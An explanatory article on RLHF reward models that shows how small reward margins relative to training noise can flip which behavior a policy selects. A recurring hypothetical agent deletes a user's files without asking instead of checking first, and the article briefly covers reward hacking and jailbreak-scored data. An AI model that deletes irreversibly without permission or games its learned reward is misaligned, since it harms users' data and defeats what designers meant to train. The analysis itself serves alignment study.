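# Near-ties in learned rewards and the brittleness of behavior they select

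## How a learned reward is trained and how it selects behavior

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down a formula for how good an output is, such as a reply to a customer or a summary of a long document, but people can compare two outputs and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these judgments and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the learned reward. Developers then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The policy assigns a probability to each possible output.

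RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) treats it as one component of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on code. Developers use learned rewards for what a program can't easily check, such as tone, caution, or whether an agent should have asked before acting.

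### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the output a judge chose, and the output the judge rejected. Judges compare outputs instead of scoring them because scoring is harder. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a judge may be unsure whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

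*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Today, another language model often judges the answers instead. Lambert reports that AI ratings make up most of the popular datasets for training policies directly on comparisons.

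To turn noisy choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards and choices relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests (the Elo ratings of chess players are a special case). It gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is the exponential of a reward, p = e^r, the formula becomes

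P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Most papers write the logistic function as σ(z), with brackets. A bare σ stands for something else, reward noise, which comes up below.

The difference in rewards is the log odds that a judge will choose A. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.1 gives 52.5%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If every pair in the InstructGPT data had the same reward difference and the contractors chose independently, their agreement rate of 72.6% would correspond to a difference of about 1.6. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a difference of 0.1 is a weak preference.

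To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred option scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. When judges disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at the difference that reproduces their split.

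The resulting reward model is a usable but far from perfect predictor of people's choices. The OpenAI team divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors in the group left out 69.6% of the time.

### Only differences carry meaning

Adding 5 to the reward of every possible output for one prompt doesn't change the difference between any two rewards, because (r(A) + 5) − (r(B) + 5) = r(A) − r(B). The predicted preferences and the loss therefore stay the same. This holds for any constant, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. No constant is more correct than another, so comparisons between outputs for the same prompt can't single one out.

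This does no harm to training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant also have the same optimal policy under the standard training objective, described below. But it makes raw scores misleading to compare across prompts. An output with a reward of 1.30 on one prompt may well be worse than an output with a reward of 0.40 on another.

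Developers set the constant by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its rewards so that answers written by its own contractors averaged zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of several reward models. The median or minimum score would have been meaningless if the models had different constants, so the paper added a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each training pair toward a sum of zero. The same problem arises when measuring how much rewards vary between training runs, since a single output's score can change merely because the constant did. The difference between two outputs' scores doesn't depend on the constant.

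Doubling every reward keeps the order of the outputs but raises a predicted preference from 73% to 88%. Comparison data therefore constrain the size of a reward difference, to the extent that the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

### Margins, noise and near-ties

Consider an agent, here a language model that can run commands on a computer. A user asks it to free some disk space. In behavior A the agent lists the files it proposes to remove and asks before deleting. In behavior B it deletes them at once. The reward model gives A a reward of 1.30 and B a reward of 1.20. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented for illustration.)

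The reward margin, m, is the learned reward of the desired behavior minus that of the undesired one, for the same prompt. In the disk-space case, m = 1.30 − 1.20 = 0.10, so the reward model predicts that 52.5% of judges would choose A. A negative margin would mean that the reward model scores the undesired behavior higher.

The true gap, Δ, is how much better the desired behavior is by the designers' standard, regardless of how the reward model scores it. For the disk-space agent, Δ is plausibly large, because asking takes the user a few seconds, while deleting the only copy of a file may be irreversible. Nothing guarantees that m will reflect this difference.

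Δ may not be a number at all. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that when the only evidence is pairwise comparisons, it is unclear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. They therefore judge a reward model by how often it misorders two typical outputs. This is reasonable for chat replies, but for a choice like the agent's, designers usually have some outside measure of harm, such as hours of lost work, and even a crude measure is enough to show that Δ is large.

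Reward noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the margin across reward models retrained with different seeds or different samples of comparisons. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. If σ is 0.15 for the disk-space pair and the retrained margins follow a normal distribution centered on 0.10, then zero lies two-thirds of a standard deviation below the center. About a quarter of the retrained reward models would then have a negative margin and score B above A, even though the designers' wishes have not changed.

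A near-tie is a pair of behaviors whose reward margin m is small compared with the reward noise σ. Security against reversal depends on the ratio of m to σ, so a margin of 0.10 would be quite secure if σ were 0.02. No natural cutoff separates near-ties from other pairs. Under the same normal assumption, 16% of retrained models reverse the order when the margin equals the noise, 2.3% when it is twice the noise, and about 0.1% when it is three times the noise. The ratio is also convenient because rescaling all the rewards leaves it unchanged.

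This kind of noise is easy to find in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, identical except for their seeds. They used five seeds for pretraining, the initial phase of learning from general text, and five for the later training on the task. On a summarization task, their mid-sized models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those disagreements must have been harmless, since 16 summaries of one text will often include several that are about equally good. σ also measures only what varies between retrainings. If the judges consistently undervalued caution, every retrained model would inherit the mistake, and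 σ could still be small.

### How scores become behavior

A reward model only assigns scores. Developers can turn those scores into behavior in several ways, and the size of the margin between two scores matters more in some than in others.

The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n outputs from a model, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest learned reward, without changing the model's weights. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. The choice depends only on the order of the rewards, so multiplying them all by a positive constant has no effect on it, as Sriraman and Block point out. Suppose the n samples for the disk-space request contain both A and B and nothing that scores higher. With a margin of 0.10, the agent asks first, as it would with a margin of 10. With a retrained reward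 model whose margin is −0.05, it deletes the files. A larger n also makes it more likely that some outputs score well by mistake. Selecting such outputs is a form of reward hacking, which is raising the learned reward in ways that do not achieve what its designers wanted it to measure. Rejection sampling, a related method, also trains the model on the selected outputs, which builds the selection into its weights.

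Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the policy itself. The policy generates outputs for a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. (Some algorithms first rescale the scores within each group of samples.) Without a brake, the policy could drift toward whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reward training. The objective to maximize is

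average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's probability. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the price of departing. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. For a prompt x and an output y, the objective has an exact solution,

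π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is thus the reference policy tilted toward higher rewards, and the tilt is steeper when β is smaller. Unlike best-of-n, this method responds to the size of the margin as well as its sign. Actual training only approximates the formula, since no one can list every possible output.

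Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the method, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from another's, just like the arbitrary constant discussed earlier. Substituting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

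loss = −log logistic(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Developers can minimize this loss directly on the comparison data, without generating new outputs during training. Llama 3 Instruct and many other well-known models used DPO or a variant of it, although Lambert judges it slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. The reward is implicit in the policy, and the margin between two behaviors is β times the amount by which training has shifted their log odds relative to the reference policy. A positive margin therefore means that training raised the odds of a behavior, which may still be the less common one. If the reference policy asks first 20% of the time and deletes at once 80% of the time, and training moves the split to 30% and 70%, the implicit margin in favor of asking is positive, but the agent still usually deletes at once.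 Because there is no separate reward model, retraining with a new seed produces a new policy, and any noise in the margin directly affects how often the agent asks.

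## Where near-ties come from and when they do harm

The margin of 0.10 in the disk-space example was invented, but ordinary training data can easily produce one like it, even when the judges are careful and the reward model fits their judgments well.

### What a Bradley-Terry margin measures

Suppose many judges compare the agent that asks before deleting files (A) with the agent that deletes them at once (B), and 52.5% choose A. A reward model that reproduces this split has a margin equal to the log odds of that choice:

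m = ln(0.525 / 0.475) = 0.10.

In this formula, what B destroys affects the margin only if it changes how many judges choose A. Otherwise the margin is 0.10 whether B deletes a folder of temporary files or one holding the only copy of a dissertation. Judges who know about the dissertation will mostly choose A, but judges often see only a transcript of what the agent did, which may not show what was in the folder.

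More data doesn't solve this. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that Bradley-Terry training recovers the preference probabilities in the data if some set of scores can reproduce them. Otherwise, it converges to the scores whose predictions are closest to those probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. In both cases, the margin approaches a measure of agreement rather than the true gap Δ.

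The same problem affects pairs on which everyone agrees. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an answer that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that fixes dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly all judges would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The paper proves that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best available model. In its example, one model makes a critical medical correction worth 100 units and another improves the style of two other answers by 0.2 units each, so the second model wins on two of the three prompts.

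Whitfill and Slocum measured importance directly by collecting more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for the better of two answers. On held-out pairs, a reward model trained on these amounts predicted willingness to pay with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons alone. Some of that advantage may come from the scale of the predictions, since only the first model had learned from amounts of money. The result is still evidence that reward differences fitted to comparisons are a poor guide to how much people care.

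A small margin is also hard to estimate. If 52.5% of judges truly prefer A, it takes about 1,600 independent judgments for the 2.5-point margin over 50% to equal two standard errors. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain a single comparison per pair, so the reward model must infer the split from judgments about other, similar pairs. Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins on synthetic data with 16 items. When they kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, the trained models ranked pairs more accurately, especially with few comparisons. The improvement was largest for the pairs whose scores had been closest.

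Agreement does sometimes track the size of a gap. If every judge perceives each output's true value plus some random error, the errors are less likely to reverse a larger gap, so more judges pick the better output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if these errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output, the learned reward ranks outputs by their average value. This account of error is plausible for judges deciding which of two summaries is clearer. It fits the disk-space case badly, because the judges who choose B may perceive both options accurately but care more about finishing the job quickly.

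### Disagreement among judges

A 52.5 to 47.5 split between two behaviors, A and B, can come from a group that finds them about equally good or from two camps with firm and opposite views. Suppose half the judges look for helpfulness, and 90% of them prefer B because it finishes the task. The other half look for safety, and 95% of them prefer A. The pooled share for A is (10% + 95%) / 2 = 52.5%, which gives the same margin of 0.10 as the group with no strong preference. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judges would have a margin of −2.2, and one trained only on the safety judges would have a margin of 2.9.

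Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which criterion the judge applied. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each output by its average chance of beating a random alternative. Borda count tends to give too little weight to extreme stakes.

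Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Their comparisons teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers also proved that comparisons alone, however many, cannot always reveal which output has the highest average value. They add that a system that instead catered to whoever felt most strongly could end up serving extremists.

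Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit users can lose this way. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio between the best average utility any allowed policy could give users and the average utility the trained policy gives them. When each user supplies one comparison, every method has some distortion. If users are decisive enough to choose the best possible output over the worst 99% of the time, the unavoidable distortion is about 2.3, so users may get only about 43% of the achievable benefit. For RLHF with a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, distortion grows exponentially as users become more decisive, and it can be unbounded if the compared outputs are sampled in a correlated way. The proofs construct extreme populations, and typical losses may be much smaller.

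Disagreement is common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. After setting aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Most disagreements came from matters such as length, formatting or an ambiguous request. About one in twenty involved whether the model should refuse a request.

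Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer in these contested pairs about as strongly as in pairs where people agreed. This held even for models trained on every individual judgment instead of the majority vote. Across these models, when one contested pair and one uncontested pair were picked at random, the contested pair had the smaller reward difference only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues designed to predict a spread of opinions as well as an average reached 58% to 65%.

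These results limit the arithmetic above, where the margin of 0.10 assumes a perfect fit to the pooled judgments. A real reward model, trained on one or a few judgments per pair, may instead rely on features that usually win, such as thoroughness. Disagreement can therefore lead to a near-tie or to a confident preference that happens to match one camp. A small margin also doesn't prove that people disagreed.

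### Opposed criteria and pass/fail rewards

Developers sometimes build the conflict into the data. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, judges compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set of comparisons and one on both, then used the models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer only 49.5% of the time, against 68.2% for the combined model. These figures measure how often each model preferred one response to the other, not by how much, so they are evidence of a conflict between the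 criteria but only indirect evidence of near-ties.

Near-ties are easier to explain when developers train separate scores and add them. Suppose the two margins from the disk-space example, 2.9 for safety and −2.2 for helpfulness, each vary between retrainings with an independent standard deviation of 0.3. Each margin is very secure on its own. But if safety gets 45% of the weight and helpfulness 55%, the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a combined margin of about 0.12. The noise doesn't cancel, because independent errors add up whatever the signs of the margins, so the combined standard deviation is 0.21. About 29% of retrained pairs of models would then favor B, deleting at once. Lowering the weight on safety to 42% would make B the favorite on average.

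The judges who supply the components may also be biased against caution. In cases where people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, another judging setup gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked the user to clarify. If a similar bias affects the training data for the disk-space agent, it will shrink or reverse the margin in favor of asking first.

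A program that rewards results can produce exact ties. If it checks only whether 20 gigabytes are free at the end, A and B both earn 1. On a math problem, any route to the correct final answer earns 1, whether the model reasoned it out, guessed, or found the answer in a file it had no permission to open. There is no reward model to retrain, so the reward noise is zero, as is the margin, and something other than the reward has to settle the choice. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, equal rewards leave the odds between A and B where the reference policy had them. A small difference in pass rate can break the tie. If the simulated user fails to answer in time in 2% of training runs, asking first earns 0.98 on average and deleting at once earns 1.00, a margin of −0.02.

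### The action gap

Reinforcement learning theory offers a reason not to worry about near-ties. In a task with several steps, the value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. An agent usually has only noisy estimates of these values and picks the action with the highest estimate.

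Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. Let ε be the largest error in the value estimates for a state with two actions. If the gap between the actions' true values is larger than 2ε, the errors cannot change their order, and the agent chooses correctly. If the gap is smaller than 2ε, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses less than 2ε in value.

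The theorem also assumes that the share of states with a gap below t is at most proportional to t^ζ, so a larger ζ means fewer near-ties. The agent can then lose at most 2ε per state, and only in a share of states at most proportional to ε^ζ, so its overall loss is at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ). With ζ = 1, halving the error ε cuts this bound to a quarter. In Farahmand's simulated chain of 500 states, the loss was roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 1.85, so a tenfold drop in the error would mean about a seventyfold drop in the loss.

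Later work repeated the argument and applied it. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) trains policies with a penalty for each wrong action in proportion to the estimated gap, so that training focuses on the states where mistakes lose a lot of value. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) compares the gap with the noise. When the gap is much larger, the agent makes few mistakes, and when it is much smaller, the agent "should not worry, either". Only a gap of about the same size as the noise causes real losses. The paper also warns that errors can spread from one state to another during learning, so a bad action with a large gap can look good because it leads to a state the agent overrates.

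Repeating a mistake can turn a small gap into a larger loss. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward, with a 50% chance each time of ending up in a permanently bad state. The numbers are set so that eating once and then abstaining is worse than always abstaining by a small amount ε. An estimation error of ε can make the agent eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst possible policy. The total loss is ε / (1 − γ/2), where γ, the discount factor, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ close to 1, the loss is almost 2ε, and it grows no further because the agent soon lands in the bad state. If the mistake always brought the agent back to the same choice, the loss would be ε / (1 − γ), or 100ε with γ = 0.99.

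Bellemare and colleagues changed the value calculation to assume that the agent will keep repeating any action that returns it to the same state. In the cake example, this widens the gap from ε to ε / (1 − γ/2), and abstaining is still the best action. On a simulated bicycle, the new rule took fewer rounds of computation to produce policies that balanced and reached the goal. Related rules improved a well-known game-playing agent on a set of 60 Atari games.

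Widening the gap can slow learning when the agent currently favors the wrong action, because it further lowers the estimated value of the right one. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, measured this on a chain of 11 states. The standard method found the best policy after 78 iterations and a gap-widening method after 138. Their compromise, which widens only the gaps that are still small, took 113. These methods make it easier to find the action the reward favors, but they don't correct errors in the reward, so they help only to the extent that the reward reflects what matters.

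### When the margin understates the stakes

In all of this theory, the action gap determines both how easily the agent makes a mistake and how much value it loses by making one. With a learned reward, the margin m determines how easily training ends up favoring the undesired behavior, while a separate quantity, the true gap Δ, determines how much worse that behavior is.

If the two are equal, the classical argument works, and a short calculation shows how well. Suppose the margin varies between retrainings with a normal distribution centered on Δ, with standard deviation σ, and the system adopts whichever behavior scores higher. The chance that it adopts the undesired one is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected loss is the cost multiplied by this chance:

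expected loss = Δ · Φ(−Δ/σ).

The expected loss is small when Δ is small, because mistakes do little harm, and when Δ is large, because mistakes are rare. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at Δ = 0.75σ, where the expected loss is 0.17σ. Noise in the reward can't cause a larger average loss than this, however serious the choice.

Now suppose that the margin is centered on only a fraction c of the true gap. The expected loss becomes

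Δ · Φ(−cΔ/σ).

Substituting u = cΔ gives (1/c) · u · Φ(−u/σ), which is the earlier formula divided by c. The peak therefore rises to 0.17σ/c and moves to Δ = 0.75σ/c. With c = 0.1, the worst case is ten times as bad and occurs in a choice that matters ten times as much.

| True gap | Chance of mistake, c = 1 | Expected loss, c = 1 | Chance of mistake, c = 0.1 | Expected loss, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
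| 0.1σ | 46% | 0.05σ | 50% | 0.05σ |
| 0.75σ | 23% | 0.17σ | 47% | 0.35σ |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.05σ | 42% | 0.84σ |
| 7.5σ | practically 0 | practically 0 | 23% | 1.70σ |
| 20σ | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2.3% | 0.46σ |

The comparison assumes that σ stays the same when the margin shrinks. The factor c matters when the margins of some choices are compressed relative to those of others but their noise is not. The log-odds argument gives a reason to expect this for choices whose consequences judges can't see.

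It also suggests that c won't be constant. If 52.5% of judges choose A whatever is on the disk, the margin stays centered on 0.10 as the stakes rise, and the expected loss keeps rising without a peak. With the earlier reward noise of 0.15, about a quarter of retrainings reverse the order. On a scale where ordinary pairs have margins equal to their true gaps, the expected loss is then 0.025 for a true gap of 0.10 and 2.5 for a true gap of 10.

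Farahmand's theorem still holds here, but it is little help because it guarantees a small loss only when the errors in the behaviors' values are small. With a margin of 0.10 in place of a true gap of 10, the value of at least one of the two behaviors is off by at least 4.95.

The expected loss is also an average over many retrainings, whereas a developer typically releases one model to all its users. A one-in-four chance of reversal then means a one-in-four chance that every user gets the agent that deletes without asking. Statisticians face a similar problem when they use trial results to decide whether to adopt a treatment. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) considers rules that minimize the average squared loss, which gives large losses extra weight. For the simple rule of picking the option with the higher estimate, squaring moves the worst case from a true difference of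 0.75σ to about 1.2σ. Under the rule that performs best in the worst case, the probability of treatment rises smoothly with the ratio of the estimated effect to its standard error, rather than jumping when the estimate crosses zero. Hedging this way with an agent that can access people's files would avoid the risk of harming every user but make it almost certain that some are harmed.

### The four combinations

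Whether a near-tie is dangerous thus depends on both the learned margin and the true gap. In the table below, a learned margin is small or large relative to the reward noise, and a true gap is small or large relative to the loss designers would tolerate.

| | Small true gap | Large true gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Small learned margin** | Two equally clear summaries. Retraining may change the choice, at little cost. | Asking before deleting files or deleting them at once. Retraining may reverse a serious choice. |
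| **Large learned margin** | Two equally good answers, one of them longer. The reward model has a stable preference for no good reason. | Sound medical advice or dangerous advice. The choice is stable, and right if the margin is positive. |

A reward model is oversensitive if it gives different rewards to equally good outputs. Zhang and colleagues found this in a standard reward model trained on the majority votes in MultiPref. For pairs that most people had called a tie, the model still gave the output it scored higher an average winning probability of 66%, compared with 79% for pairs on which people agreed. Developers can remove the reward gaps between equally good answers, but only if they know which answers are equally good.

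When one behavior is much better than another, a learned reward that favors the worse one by a large margin does more harm than a near-tie, and comparing seeds would reveal no instability. Fixing this requires correcting the data or the criteria, because reducing the noise would only make training select the worse behavior more consistently.

The two cases with small margins are harder to tell apart because the reward model can give two interchangeable summaries the same scores as the two ways of freeing disk space. Weighting mistakes by the estimated gap, as Farahmand and colleagues do, would give mistakes on both pairs the same low weight. To tell the pairs apart, designers need information about Δ from outside the comparisons, such as a rule about irreversible actions or judgments of importance like those Whitfill and Slocum collected.

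## Why a small change in reward can flip the best behavior

An agent may ask before deleting files when trained with one reward model, but delete them without asking when trained with another that gives nearly the same scores. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains such reversals by analyzing how the best policy depends on the reward. A slight change in rewards only slightly changes the value an agent can achieve, but it can completely change the behavior that achieves it.

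### Values move smoothly

Xu analyzes tasks with several steps, where an action's optimal value is again its value if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose a developer changes the reward function, but no single reward moves by more than ε. Let D be the largest resulting change in the optimal value of any action. That value has two parts. The immediate reward moves by at most ε. The rest is γ times the best value available in the next state, which moves by at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, and rearranging gives

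D ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

The bound is the sum ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is the total effect of an error of ε at every step. With γ = 0.9, changing each reward by at most 0.01 changes each value by at most 0.1.

### Best actions can drop out

An optimal agent picks an action with the highest value. Usually there is only one, but sometimes several tie. Xu uses a standard theorem about maximization to show that a small enough change in reward can't make an action optimal if its value was clearly lower. But such a change can break a tie, abruptly making some of the tied actions no longer optimal.

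Suppose asking first and deleting immediately both have a value of 1.20. If the reward for deleting rises by 0.001, deleting becomes the only best action. Asking is no longer a best action, although its value hasn't changed.

Xu proves that the best policy varies continuously with the reward function wherever the best action is unique under that function and all those close to it. Since a language model chooses among separate tokens, a small enough change in reward then leaves the best choice unchanged. Where two or more actions tie for best, even a tiny change in reward can make the policy jump from one to another.

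The proof adds ε to the value of a tied action that the policy does not currently pick. In a one-step task, this means adding ε to the action's reward. In a longer task, raising one reward also raises the values of earlier states, so Xu starts from the desired values and calculates each action's reward as its value minus γ times the expected best value in the next state. These rewards differ from the originals by at most (1 + γ)ε. However small ε is, the action with the added ε is now the only best one, so the policy has to switch to it.

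Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. If a policy divides its probability evenly among k tied actions, any bonus for one of them, however small, raises that action's probability from 1/k to 1. This shifts half of the probability in a two-way tie and 90% of it in a ten-way tie.

### How large a gap prevents a flip

The bound on values also gives a working rule for actions that don't tie exactly. When rewards move by at most ε, the value of the best action can fall by at most ε / (1 − γ), and the value of its closest rival can rise by at most the same amount. The best action therefore can't change if

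value gap > 2ε / (1 − γ).

This is the 2ε condition from Farahmand's work on the action gap, with errors in the rewards instead of the values. No smaller threshold works for every task. If two actions each commit the agent to a constant reward forever, lowering the better reward by ε and raising the other by ε reduces the gap between their values by 2ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the gap has to exceed 2 to guarantee that the best action stays the same.

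A reward model usually scores a whole output once, so errors do not accumulate over steps. The rule then becomes m > 2ε, where m is the reward margin and ε is the largest change in either score. In the disk-space example the margin was 0.10, so asking first still scores higher as long as neither score changes by 0.05 or more.

The rule is cautious because it assumes that the two scores move in opposite directions. If a retrained model scores both behaviors 0.5 higher, ε is 0.5 but the margin is still 0.10. The order depends on how much the margin changes. Retraining also doesn't guarantee a limit on the size of the errors, so developers can rarely choose a value for ε with confidence. They can use the ratio of the margin to the reward noise σ to get a probability of reversal, but not a guarantee that the order will hold.

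### Equal rewards, unequal behavior

When a small perturbation flips the best action, the agent loses little of the reward it was trained on. Xu argues that this small loss is acceptable in Go, where the reward is winning and the moves are only a means to it. With a language model, people use the output itself, and the reward is an imperfect stand-in for what they want from it.

Xu writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. A policy that is optimal for the training reward may reach a state where another action is equally good by the training reward and better by the missing part. The policy is then not optimal for the true reward, because switching to that action would lose no training reward and gain some of the missing part.

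The earlier pass/fail check on free disk space creates this situation because it leaves out the harm from losing a file. The theorem does not limit the size of the missing part, so the loss can be as large as the true gap Δ.

Xu extends the results to models trained on several rewards by combining the rewards into one weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1 and no reward changes by more than ε, the sum also changes by at most ε, so the same theorems apply. This analysis keeps the weights fixed, so it doesn't cover reversals caused by changing them, as in the earlier safety and helpfulness example.

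### What a KL penalty does to the cliff

A KL penalty turns the jump into a slope.

The slope follows from the exact solution of the penalized objective, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

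log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant.

Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A removes the constant:

log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + m/β.

Training adds m/β to the log odds of the desired behavior. Suppose the disk-space margin is 0.10, β = 0.05, and the reference policy is equally likely to ask first (A) or delete at once (B) and does nothing else. Then m/β = 2, the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and the agent asks first 88% of the time. If a retrained reward model has a margin of −0.10, the agent asks first only 12% of the time. That is a big change, but margins between −0.10 and 0.10 would produce rates between 12% and 88%.

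The steepness of the slope depends on β. Near an even split, a small change in the margin changes the probability by 1/(4β) times as much, so with β = 0.05, each 0.01 of margin changes the probability by about five percentage points. With β = 0.001, a margin of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that common settings, including weak penalties, tend to make the best policy concentrate on a single kind of output. It notes that with a penalty strength of 0.001, effectively only one solution survives. Under a weak penalty, the probability is a continuous function of the margin, but in practice it changes nearly as abruptly as a jump.

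*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to maximizing average reward, which by itself pushes a policy toward a single outcome. The KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

The reference policy also determines where the slope lies. The two behaviors become equally likely when

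m = β log[π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)].

If the reference policy asks first 20% of the time and deletes at once 80% of the time, then with β = 0.05 the agent is equally likely to do either when the reward margin in favor of asking is about 0.07. At a margin of 0.10 the agent asks 65% of the time, and at −0.10 it asks 3% of the time.

Developers can't detect a reversal only from how far the policy has moved from the reference. If the reference is equally likely to ask or to delete at once, a policy that asks 88% of the time and one that asks 12% of the time have the same KL divergence from it, about 0.33. A policy that always deletes at once has a divergence of only 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

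### Exact ties under a KL penalty

When two outputs have exactly the same reward, the odds between them stay the same as under the reference policy, however weak the penalty is. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines this case for pass/fail rewards. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, including one that gives the same passing answer every time. Adding a penalty leaves a single best policy, which approaches the reference policy restricted to passing outputs as the penalty weight β approaches zero. Passing outputs therefore keep the same odds relative to each other.

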